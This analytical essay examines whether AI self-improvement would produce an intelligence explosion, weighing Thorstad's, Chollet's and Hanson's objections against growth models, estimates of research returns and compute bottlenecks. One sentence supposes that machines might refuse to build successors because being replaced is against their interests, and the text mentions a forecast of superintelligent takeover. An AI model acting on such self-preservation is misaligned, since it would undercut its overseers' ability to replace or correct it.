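Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the risks of AI, looked for evidence about recalcitrance in human evolution. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he defined recursive self-improvement as improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. Evolution had no such loop, since our ancestors did not redesign their children's brains. Yet brain size roughly tripled over about three million years.

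Yudkowsky argued that if each step up in intelligence had been much harder than the last, evolution should have taken far longer over the later steps, and we see no such slowdown. In Bostrom's terms, natural selection's optimisation power stayed about the same and recalcitrance did not rise sharply. A machine that could also use its gains in intelligence to improve its own design should do better still.

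This is better evidence than the example of Turing, because it covers many steps instead of one. But it stops at the human level, where the third premise begins. It is also hard to say how much intelligence those steps added. Humans can build spacecraft and chimpanzees can't, but people had essentially modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they had writing. Much of the immense gap in ability may come from crossing a single threshold, after which knowledge could build up from one generation to the next. An AI trained on human writing already has most of that benefit, so it can't gain it a second time.

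### Thorstad's reasons for expecting a slowdown

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He gives five objections to the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude above ours.

He begins by arguing that sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so claims of it need extraordinary evidence. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but as of December 2026 it is a little over eight billion.

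Defenders of the singularity hypothesis usually reply by arguing for a weaker version of it. In *rebooting the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini presents a paper he wrote with the researcher Tom Davidson. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but a short burst of important gains as credible. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad discusses why defenders keep retreating to weaker versions when challenged.

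Thorstad has a point, because a weaker claim has weaker consequences, and its defenders must show separately that the resulting machines would be dangerous. But the dark-forest argument needs only a weak version. He notes that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers far too slow for an explosion. Yet a hunter 200 light years away could not respond in that time, because it would see the growth begin 200 years late and its strike would take at least another 200 years to arrive.

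Another reason is that good ideas get harder to find, as they would for machines too. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.

Rising difficulty does not slow progress if research effort rises fast enough to make up for it, and self-improving AI would supply more effort as it improved. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states that self-improvement has to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Thorstad's own example of Moore's law is less discouraging than it looks, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times between 1971 and 2014, while the effort needed for each doubling doubled only about four times.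 If the researchers had been programs whose number grew with the transistor count, they would easily have kept up. Whether AI research has returns as high as these has to be measured.

The argument also depends on whether more programs amount to more researchers. A commenter on Kirk-Giannini's post doubted it because copies of one AI share the same ideas and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered with an imaginary engineer called Ava. A firm that hires more and more engineers has to accept weaker ones, but a firm that copies Ava doesn't, and each copy can retrain and have new ideas. The commenter thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory". Both are probably right at different scales, since ten Avas might do the work of ten people, but a million would surely do less than the work of a million people.

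Making more copies of an AI would not make any one of them cleverer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard growth models for measuring research by efficiency, which blurs the difference between running AI more cheaply and making it more capable. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says that such models describe a "labour explosion". Chalmers had already argued that a labour explosion might be nearly enough. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in years. Such a being would be far beyond us even if each of its thoughts were one a human could have.

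Thorstad's next reason is that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is correct, and chip factories and long experiments may well be such bottlenecks. But a tenfold speed-up is still large. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that it would fit a decade of AI development into one year.

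Thorstad also points to physical constraints, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. The ultimate limits of physics are too remote to help his case much, but an explosion could stop long before it reached them. Ord lists several nearer limits, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and a lack of training data in fields where knowledge is hard to write down. Genewein and colleagues agree that such obstacles usually turn rapid growth into an S-shaped curve, but add that nobody knows when this will happen to AI research.

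Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

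Ord shows that this depends on the scale. Researchers measure chess ability in Elo points, which are logarithmic in a player's odds of winning. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten each time. Neither scale is obviously the true one. Weather is a poor test for a different reason, because chaos limits how far ahead even a perfect mind could forecast it.

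Ord's point helps defenders less than it may seem, because they too must choose a scale before claiming exponential growth in intelligence. Chalmers admitted in 2010 that his argument would fail on some logarithmic measures. A more useful measure would be how many years of human-led progress machines make in one year, which matters to a neighbour and doesn't depend on a definition of intelligence.

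### Many small improvements

The economist Robin Hanson objected to a different part of the argument. In a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, he argued that progress mostly comes from many small improvements that spread as people sell, copy and combine them. Yudkowsky thought one project, possibly in a single building, might find a few deep insights and race ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected the gains to speed up the whole world economy, without putting any one project far in front.

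The evidence since then supports Hanson on the sources of progress. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, largely because of many incremental changes. But that rate also shows that small improvements can add up quickly. *Superintelligence Strategy* also replaces the picture of a single machine editing itself with one of a population of AIs designing the next generation together.

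*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports a review which concluded that extremely rapid growth probably follows once minds become cheap to copy, and that Hanson's models support this. Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about who would end up with the power, and never argued that growth would stay slow. His disagreement counts against Naudé's forecast that one superintelligence will take over. Who holds the power is vital to people on the planet, but to a hunter light years away, the planet would be dangerous whether one machine or ten thousand companies ran it.

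### Minds and their settings

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics who think basic constraints or diminishing returns would prevent an explosion. In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its setting. A human brain works well in a human body, among other people, with a civilisation's tools and books, but it might not survive a week in an octopus's body. He also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely have exceptional effects on the world, since their circumstances limit them as much as their brains do. On this view, civilisation as a whole improves itself, while improving the brain alone soon stops helping.

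Chalmers had faced a similar objection from critics who stressed the role of the body and culture in intelligence. He replied that if these are essential, engineers can supply them by giving an AI a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems. Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that human brains evolved for life on the savannah and still got people to the Moon. Together, the replies suggest that a mind may need some environment without being confined to the one that shaped it.

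These replies weaken the claim that a superhuman mind is impossible, but Chollet is still right that intelligence can't replace a laboratory or a telescope. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its surroundings change will spend a lot of time waiting. His alternative would still give a dark-forest hunter little reassurance. In his account, civilisation has been improving itself all along, and ours took only about two centuries to get from James Watt's steam engine to the Voyager probes.

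In 2019, Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Thorstad suggests this definition as one way to make claims about growing intelligence precise. Researchers could use it to check whether each generation of AI learns from less experience than the last, which is much closer to what Chalmers needs than a count of transistors.

### Deciding not to continue

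Even if machines could keep building better machines, they or their owners might not do it. Chalmers calls obstacles to the ability itself *structural*. They include a ceiling on intelligence, a failure to get started and diminishing returns. Defeaters, which keep the ability from being used, can be *situational*, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy, or *motivational*, such as a law against the research or a lack of interest in it. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to stop an explosion.

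Humans might ban the work or slow it down, and Ord suggests several ways to do so, including a limit on monthly capability growth and compulsory pauses at certain capability levels. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might prevent such AI, they generally thought not, because another country would then build it first. Machines might also refuse to do the work, since a machine clever enough to design its own replacement may be clever enough to see that being replaced is not in its interests.

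A single machine that wanted to build better successors could restart the process, but only if nobody more powerful could stop it. Restraint therefore has to last. A ten-year pause would hardly change the calculations of a hunter who has to wait centuries for news, even though it could matter enormously to the people living through it.

### The premise that carries the weight

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which in turn depends mostly on the proportionality thesis. The first two premises are now fairly easy to believe. Thorstad's case is almost entirely about whether improvement continues once those two hold, and Chollet's is largely about the same question.

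The thesis is an empirical claim. Philosophers can help settle what we should measure, and they have shown that with some measures of intelligence, the choice of scale alone makes the thesis true or false. But we can't learn from a definition of intelligence how much harder the hundredth improvement will be than the first. That depends on facts about machines and research, and on how much people spend.

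The claim is also hard to test. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that even real gains in a system's ability to improve itself over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration. Ord's mathematical version of this point is that we can't tell from the returns over any finite period whether growth would eventually go to infinity.

Chalmers's argument and a neighbouring civilisation's fear both require the gains in intelligence to last long enough to make a harmless civilisation dangerous, not to continue without limit. Researchers could observe whether the gains lasted as each generation of machines appeared, but they could not infer from the early generations how later ones would perform.

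## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

A better AI is a better researcher, but it also faces harder problems, because people and earlier machines have already made the easy improvements. Self-improvement speeds up or fades depending on which effect is larger. Economists compare the two using the *returns to research*, or r, which is the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the total research put into it doubles.

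### A model of AI that does its own research

Let S be the performance of AI software, measured by how much work it does on a fixed set of computers. Let R be the total research on it so far. If both start at 1, the definition of r gives:

S = R^r

If r is 2, doubling the total research multiplies performance by four. If r is 0.5, doubling performance takes four times the total research.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire them. Now suppose that AI takes over all of the work and the number of computers stays the same. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research in a month, so R grows in proportion to S, with k as a constant:

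dR/dt = kS = kR^r

Each time S doubles, the AI works twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

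| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 40 months | 41 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 25 years | 164 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 1,023 years | About a million years |

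Performance keeps increasing even when its growth fades. At r = 0.8, it eventually grows as the fourth power of time, and at r = 0.5 it grows linearly.

People living through the improvement would have less than four years to adapt if r = 2, but several generations if r = 0.8. The difference would hardly matter to a hunter 200 light years away, who needs at least 400 years to respond, because even at r = 0.75 a millionfold gain takes only about 390 years. This assumes that software can improve a millionfold and, more doubtfully, that a planet becomes more dangerous in proportion to its software's improvement.

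The model also ignores duplicated effort. Two thousand researchers rarely make progress twice as fast as one thousand, because some of them end up doing the same work. Ord notes that several recent models of self-improvement start from a theory the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which has a number for each problem. Doubling the researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Each doubling of performance then divides the growth rate that a given group of researchers can achieve by 2^β. In these terms:

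r = λ/β

Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but duplication weakens the acceleration. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is 2, as in the top row of the table, but ten doublings take 62 months instead of 40.

### Why nothing becomes infinite

At r = 2, the doublings in the table take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months, 4.2 months and so on. However many there are, they all fit into 41 months. With t in months, the exact solution is:

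S = 1/(1 − t/41)²

At t = 41, the formula divides by zero and S becomes infinite, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes this would actually happen. Many processes grow exponentially at first and later level off, and accelerating growth can level off too. The formula could be accurate over an enormous range of capability and still fail before t = 41, because S passes a thousand about 40 days before then.

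Ord also distrusts the infinity for a more specific reason. The equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain instantly speeds up the search for the next one. But real AI improves in steps. A model helps design its successor, the developers train that successor, and only then can it start work. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the *generation time*.

To reach infinite capability by a fixed date, the AI would have to improve itself infinitely many times before then, so the time per generation must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. But if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total grows without limit and the AI never reaches infinity. Ord proves that larger gains can't make up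 for slow generations. Even an AI that improves by an ever larger factor each year still has finite capability on every date.

An early example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff satisfies this condition. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But nobody can build a new generation of chips in a millisecond, so this acceleration would have to stop before then.

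Growth can still be very fast without the infinity. If improvements in the r = 2 example take effect only once every three months, then by my arithmetic S never becomes infinite, but it has passed a thousand after 51 months instead of 40, and a million after 57 months instead of 41.

In Ord's analysis, when improvements come in steps, growth is normally faster than exponential but not infinite. So an intelligence explosion can be plausible even though nothing real can grow to infinity.

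Ord instead uses r for the exponent in the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the AI's capability. If A is software performance, his exponent equals 2 − 1/r, where this r is the returns to research, as above. His exponent exceeds 1 exactly when the returns to research do, so both versions give the same condition for accelerating growth.

### A forecast that expired on 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a formula of this kind to the history of world population. In their model, population becomes infinite in 2026, a date that has just passed.

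Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate. They form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is in effect a single player in a game against nature. More people could then mean better technology and faster growth. With N for population and a and k as constants, the equation is:

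dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of k was 0.99, so the growth of N was almost proportional to N². Total research R obeys nearly the same equation in the model above when r is 2. With t as the year, the fitted curve was:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%, which is impressive for two thousand years of history. The curve reaches infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the article's title gives the date as Friday 13 November. By the article's calculation, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

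The formula predicted world population well for decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. It fell behind around 2000, according to the online article *End of the world in 2026?*. The formula gives about 11 billion people for 2010 and 27 billion for 2020. The actual population on 13 November 2026 was a little over eight billion.

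The curve failed because it required the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate peaked at about 2% in the late 1960s and then fell, mainly because people had fewer children. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the model's lack of a resource limit. Such a limit explains why population could not follow the curve forever, but not why it left the curve when it did, since famine didn't cause the slowdown.

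Von Foerster and his colleagues allowed for a change in behaviour, since their subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth following the same pattern as over the previous two thousand years. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just over two children. Birth rates fell a long way without any such worldwide mechanism.

The margin of five and a half years measured how precisely the data fixed the date if the curve was right, not how likely the curve was to stay right. Even the date was less certain than it looked, because *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonably good fit with a doomsday around 2100 and k at 1.17. The 1960 article treats the forecast as a modest extrapolation, since its date is only 4% beyond the last data point, but over those few decades the curve climbs from about three billion people to infinity.

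The population's growth rate began to fall about thirty years before the population fell behind the curve. A forecaster who looked only at the total would have thought the formula was working long after the mechanism behind it had failed. For anyone watching for an intelligence explosion, the time each doubling takes would similarly give an earlier warning of a slowdown than the level of AI performance.

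The formula's failure is a good reason to distrust any forecast that depends on the acceleration continuing, but it is not evidence that accelerating growth is impossible. Population did accelerate for a very long time, and the formula correctly predicted one more doubling after 1960.

### Measuring the returns to research

When performance and research have both grown steadily for some time, researchers can estimate r by dividing one growth rate by the other:

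r = growth rate of performance / growth rate of research

The best-known evidence on the difficulty of research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues concluded that they are. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence as showing that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed much more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

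Even so, r can be well above 1. Under Moore's law, transistor counts doubled about twenty times from 1971 to 2014, while research effort doubled a little over four times. That gives an r of nearly 5, with each doubling of transistors taking about 15% more research than the last.

Several groups have estimated r for AI software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) studied computer chess, where researchers can measure how much less computing a newer program needs to play as well as an older one. Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r for language models and for computer vision, the task of recognising what is in an image. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, collects these figures and adds a new one from October 2026. The last column of the table shows the simple model's result for each central estimate,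 assuming the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.7 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 years |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the price of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8.2 years |

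Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models rules out fading growth. The ranges also cover very different timescales. In the chess range, ten doublings would take about 550 years at the bottom and about seven years at the top.

Every estimate has the same basic weakness of describing a period when people did most of the research. Staff numbers are a reasonable measure of research effort only if the staff do most of the work. If AI tools were already doing much of it, research effort grew faster than staff numbers, and r is lower than the estimate. Laboratories also had more computers for experiments each year, but the model's AI researchers would not.

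The value of r could also change, for example from 1.9 over the next five doublings to 0.6 over the five after that. The chess and vision estimates cover narrow tasks and may be a poor guide to research on general-purpose AI.

### Whether, how fast and how far

Much of the recent debate is based on two papers that the research group Forethought published in 2025. They concern a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves its own software while the stock of computers stays fixed.

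Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether such an explosion would happen once AI could do all the research. They compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research effort had grown, and estimated that r is between 1 and 4. Progress would continue at a steady exponential rate if r is 1, while ten doublings would take about two and a half years if it is 4.

They also considered the time needed to train each new model. If each generation of AI made training a little faster, the time between generations would keep shrinking. Ord points out that they did not expect this to continue forever, since training time would presumably reach some minimum.

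Davidson and Thomas Houlden's estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* depend on three things: how much research speeds up when AI first takes over, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They put r at 1.2, based on computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting more than ten.

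These percentages are more moderate than either side of the debate usually expects, but the estimates behind them are weak. In the simple model, ten doublings take two and a half years if r is 3.6 and about 18,000 years if it is 0.4. The limits of software are even less certain. To estimate them, Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about how far AI might surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then asked others to review the results. When a reader objected that their range was too narrow, one of the two agreed that the criticism was fair and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

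When r is well above 1, the limits determine how far an explosion goes but have little effect on how long it takes. At r = 2, a thousandfold improvement takes 40 months and a millionfold improvement takes 41. After seeing software improve a thousandfold, people would have only about a month before finding out whether it could improve a millionfold. In practice, r would probably fall as software approached the limits, so the last few doublings would take longer.

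Chan and colleagues took up the same question in September 2026. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half.

That result depends on a fast start as well as on r. If the first doubling takes 12 months, progress in the simple model takes 3.2 years to become ten times faster at r = 1.9, and 8.2 years at r = 1.2. For this to happen in a year and a half, the first doubling would have to take between two and six months. That is possible if AI suddenly adds a huge number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

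Their paper is not independent support for the Forethought estimates, because Davidson and Eth are among its many authors and its values of r come from Ho and Whitfill. The paper describes its finding as dependent on limited data and simplified models.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

All these estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

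His own model separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on the tasks AI can already do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks AI can do. Each has its own returns, and both must be above 1 for an explosion to occur.

If only efficiency improves quickly, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves quickly, AI takes over more and more tasks, but the same computers have to do them all, so each task gets less computing power. In both cases growth eventually slows, however fast that one kind of progress is.

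Tadepalli measures efficiency by combining four estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a given level of performance has fallen. The combined estimate is that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, doubling about every nine months. Research staff grew by 0.86 a year on the same scale, or about 2.4 times each year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives returns of 1.07.

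No one has a complete list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, he finds returns of 3.45.

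The capability figure relies on the strong assumption that a task's length is a good measure of how hard it is for AI. Some short tasks, such as deciding which research question is worth a year's work, may be automated later than some that take weeks. The tests cover only 96 tasks, and Tadepalli extrapolates from them to much longer ones.

He then ran the calculation 200,000 times, with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the runs. He warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support a precise probability. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs. By the central estimate, cutting the returns on efficiency by only about 6% would prevent an explosion.

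The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and including it would make an explosion less likely. The model also never lets AI take over every research task, and it treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely a more efficient researcher. The last two simplifications could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this number would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. The four estimates he combines differ by more than a factor of ten. The fastest comes from the fall in the price of running AI models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test between April 2024 and November 2025. Used alone, it gives an r of 1.36, at which ten doublings take about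 five years. The slowest counts only improvements that help small and large models equally, and gives an r of about 0.1, at which each doubling takes several hundred times as long as the last.

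## Compute, experiments and industry as limits on speed

In the simplest growth models, research depends only on researchers, but AI researchers also have to run experiments. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 thinking and writing code and 10 waiting for an experiment to run. An AI that thinks and codes instantly would still need 10 days, so the project would go only ten times faster. Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is based on this limit.

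If a share p of the time goes to work that becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 0.9, an AI that works ten times as fast as people makes the project 5.3 times faster, and one that works a hundred times as fast makes it 9.2 times faster. Thinking even faster adds little, because the experiment is a *bottleneck*, a slow part that limits the speed of the whole project. Running the experiment in five days would raise the maximum speed-up from ten to twenty.

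*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible bottlenecks for AI that improves itself. One is human labour, if AI can do only part of the research. The other three are shortages of compute for running AI researchers, carrying out their experiments and training their successors. With a fixed stock of chips, every extra AI researcher leaves less compute for experiments.

The 100-day example assumes that the experiment takes 10 days whatever the AI does. But a cleverer researcher might find a shorter experiment or do without one, so the size of the bottleneck depends on how well thinking can replace computing.

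### How well thinking can replace computing

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A baker who runs out of flour can't make up for it with more yeast, so the elasticity between flour and yeast is close to zero. A farmer can harvest a field with a hundred people or with two people and a machine, so the elasticity between labour and machinery is high.

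If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost raises its compute per researcher by σ%. The two inputs are *substitutes* if σ is above 1 and *complements* if it is below 1.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu combine research compute K and research labour L into a single quantity of research effort, F:

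F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute in research. I calculated the table from this formula, assuming that γ is one half, compute stays fixed, and AI multiplies the number of researchers. Research effort starts at 1.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with a million times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
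| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2.58 | 35 | 320,000 | None |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a limit that adding AI researchers cannot raise. Software could then improve explosively only if ideas became easier to find as it improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, compute doesn't prevent an explosion in the long run, and returns to research, r, need only be above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the threshold for r is higher. It is 2 if compute and labour have equal weight, and all the central estimates for AI software in the previous section are below that.

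Even with a ceiling, AI could raise research effort up to sixteenfold at σ = 0.8, enough to fit more than a decade of today's research into a year before harder problems slowed it down.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that thinking and computing are good substitutes.

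But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, and those models have kept growing. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of these experiments, they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

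The same 27 observations therefore support opposite forecasts, and both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The higher estimate depends on how they calculate the price of compute. A different method reduces it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 that separates the two forecasts, but too close to it to settle which is right.

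### Getting more from each experiment

A lab short of compute can test ideas on small models. If results from models a thousandth of full size carry over to full-size ones, the lab can run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one large one. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed saving like this doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion happens. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Whitfill and Wu also note that algorithms that suit one generation of models may not suit a much larger one.

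AI could also choose its experiments more carefully. If only one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement, a researcher with perfect judgement could skip the other nineteen and progress twenty times as fast. Better judgement couldn't speed up progress any further, because the researcher would still have to run the experiment that works.

More efficient algorithms reduce the compute that each experiment needs. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of language models by 1%. Such gains could recur many times, but they relieve the bottleneck only if the company doesn't use the saved compute to train larger models. If it does, experiments near the size of its best model also need more compute, and the company can run no more of them than before.

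These replies make it hard to believe that σ is zero, since AI could surely get more out of existing chips. But they don't show that thinking could keep replacing experiments through twenty doublings.

### Software, chips and industry

A civilisation short of compute can build more chips, but its self-improvement then depends on factories as well as programs. Self-improvement can run through three loops, which differ in what machines have to build before the next round can start. A loop is *closed* when machines do every step, and none of the three is closed on Earth today.

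| Loop | What it has to build | One round at present | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Better programs and models for existing computers | Several months | Faster training and smaller experiments |
| Chips | Chips, memory, data centres and their power supply as well | About two years for a new generation of chips, longer for a new factory | Automated design and construction |
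| Industry | Mines, power stations, machine tools, robots and spacecraft as well | Decades | Robots that can build more robots and the factories to make them |

Computing power is growing quickly even with people in the chip loop. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The record for computing power in a single data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024 by Epoch AI's count.

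The number of AI agents that the world's chips can run is rising faster than the chips' raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), compares that figure with 2.6× growth in raw computing power. The figures differ because new chips can improve more at running AI models than their raw speed suggests. An economist who counted only calculations per second would therefore underestimate the growth in AI labour and overestimate the growth in compute for experiments relative to it.

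So far this is ordinary exponential growth, a steady doubling every nine months, rather than an explosion. Growth in chip sales has slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Much of the growth in compute comes from companies spending more money. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position need outside money or higher revenue to keep increasing their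 spending.

The physical bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected memory shipments to estimate that the hardware produced by the end of 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models. Working day and night, these agents would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Delays in building data centres could slow their deployment, and nobody knows whether there will be enough paid work for them.

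*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If so, paying customers will compete with AI research for chips, and a company will have to give up revenue to run more experiments.

Industry as a whole moves much more slowly. If humanity's power use rises by 1% a year, it takes about 70 years to double. Faster growth is physically possible, since a solar panel in a sunny place takes roughly a year to produce as much energy as its manufacture consumed. Machines that could build panels, along with the mines and factories needed to make them, without human help might therefore double their energy supply within a few years. But nobody has built an industry that can copy itself, and a superintelligence would have to build the first one with existing equipment.

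### Institutions and the pace of adoption

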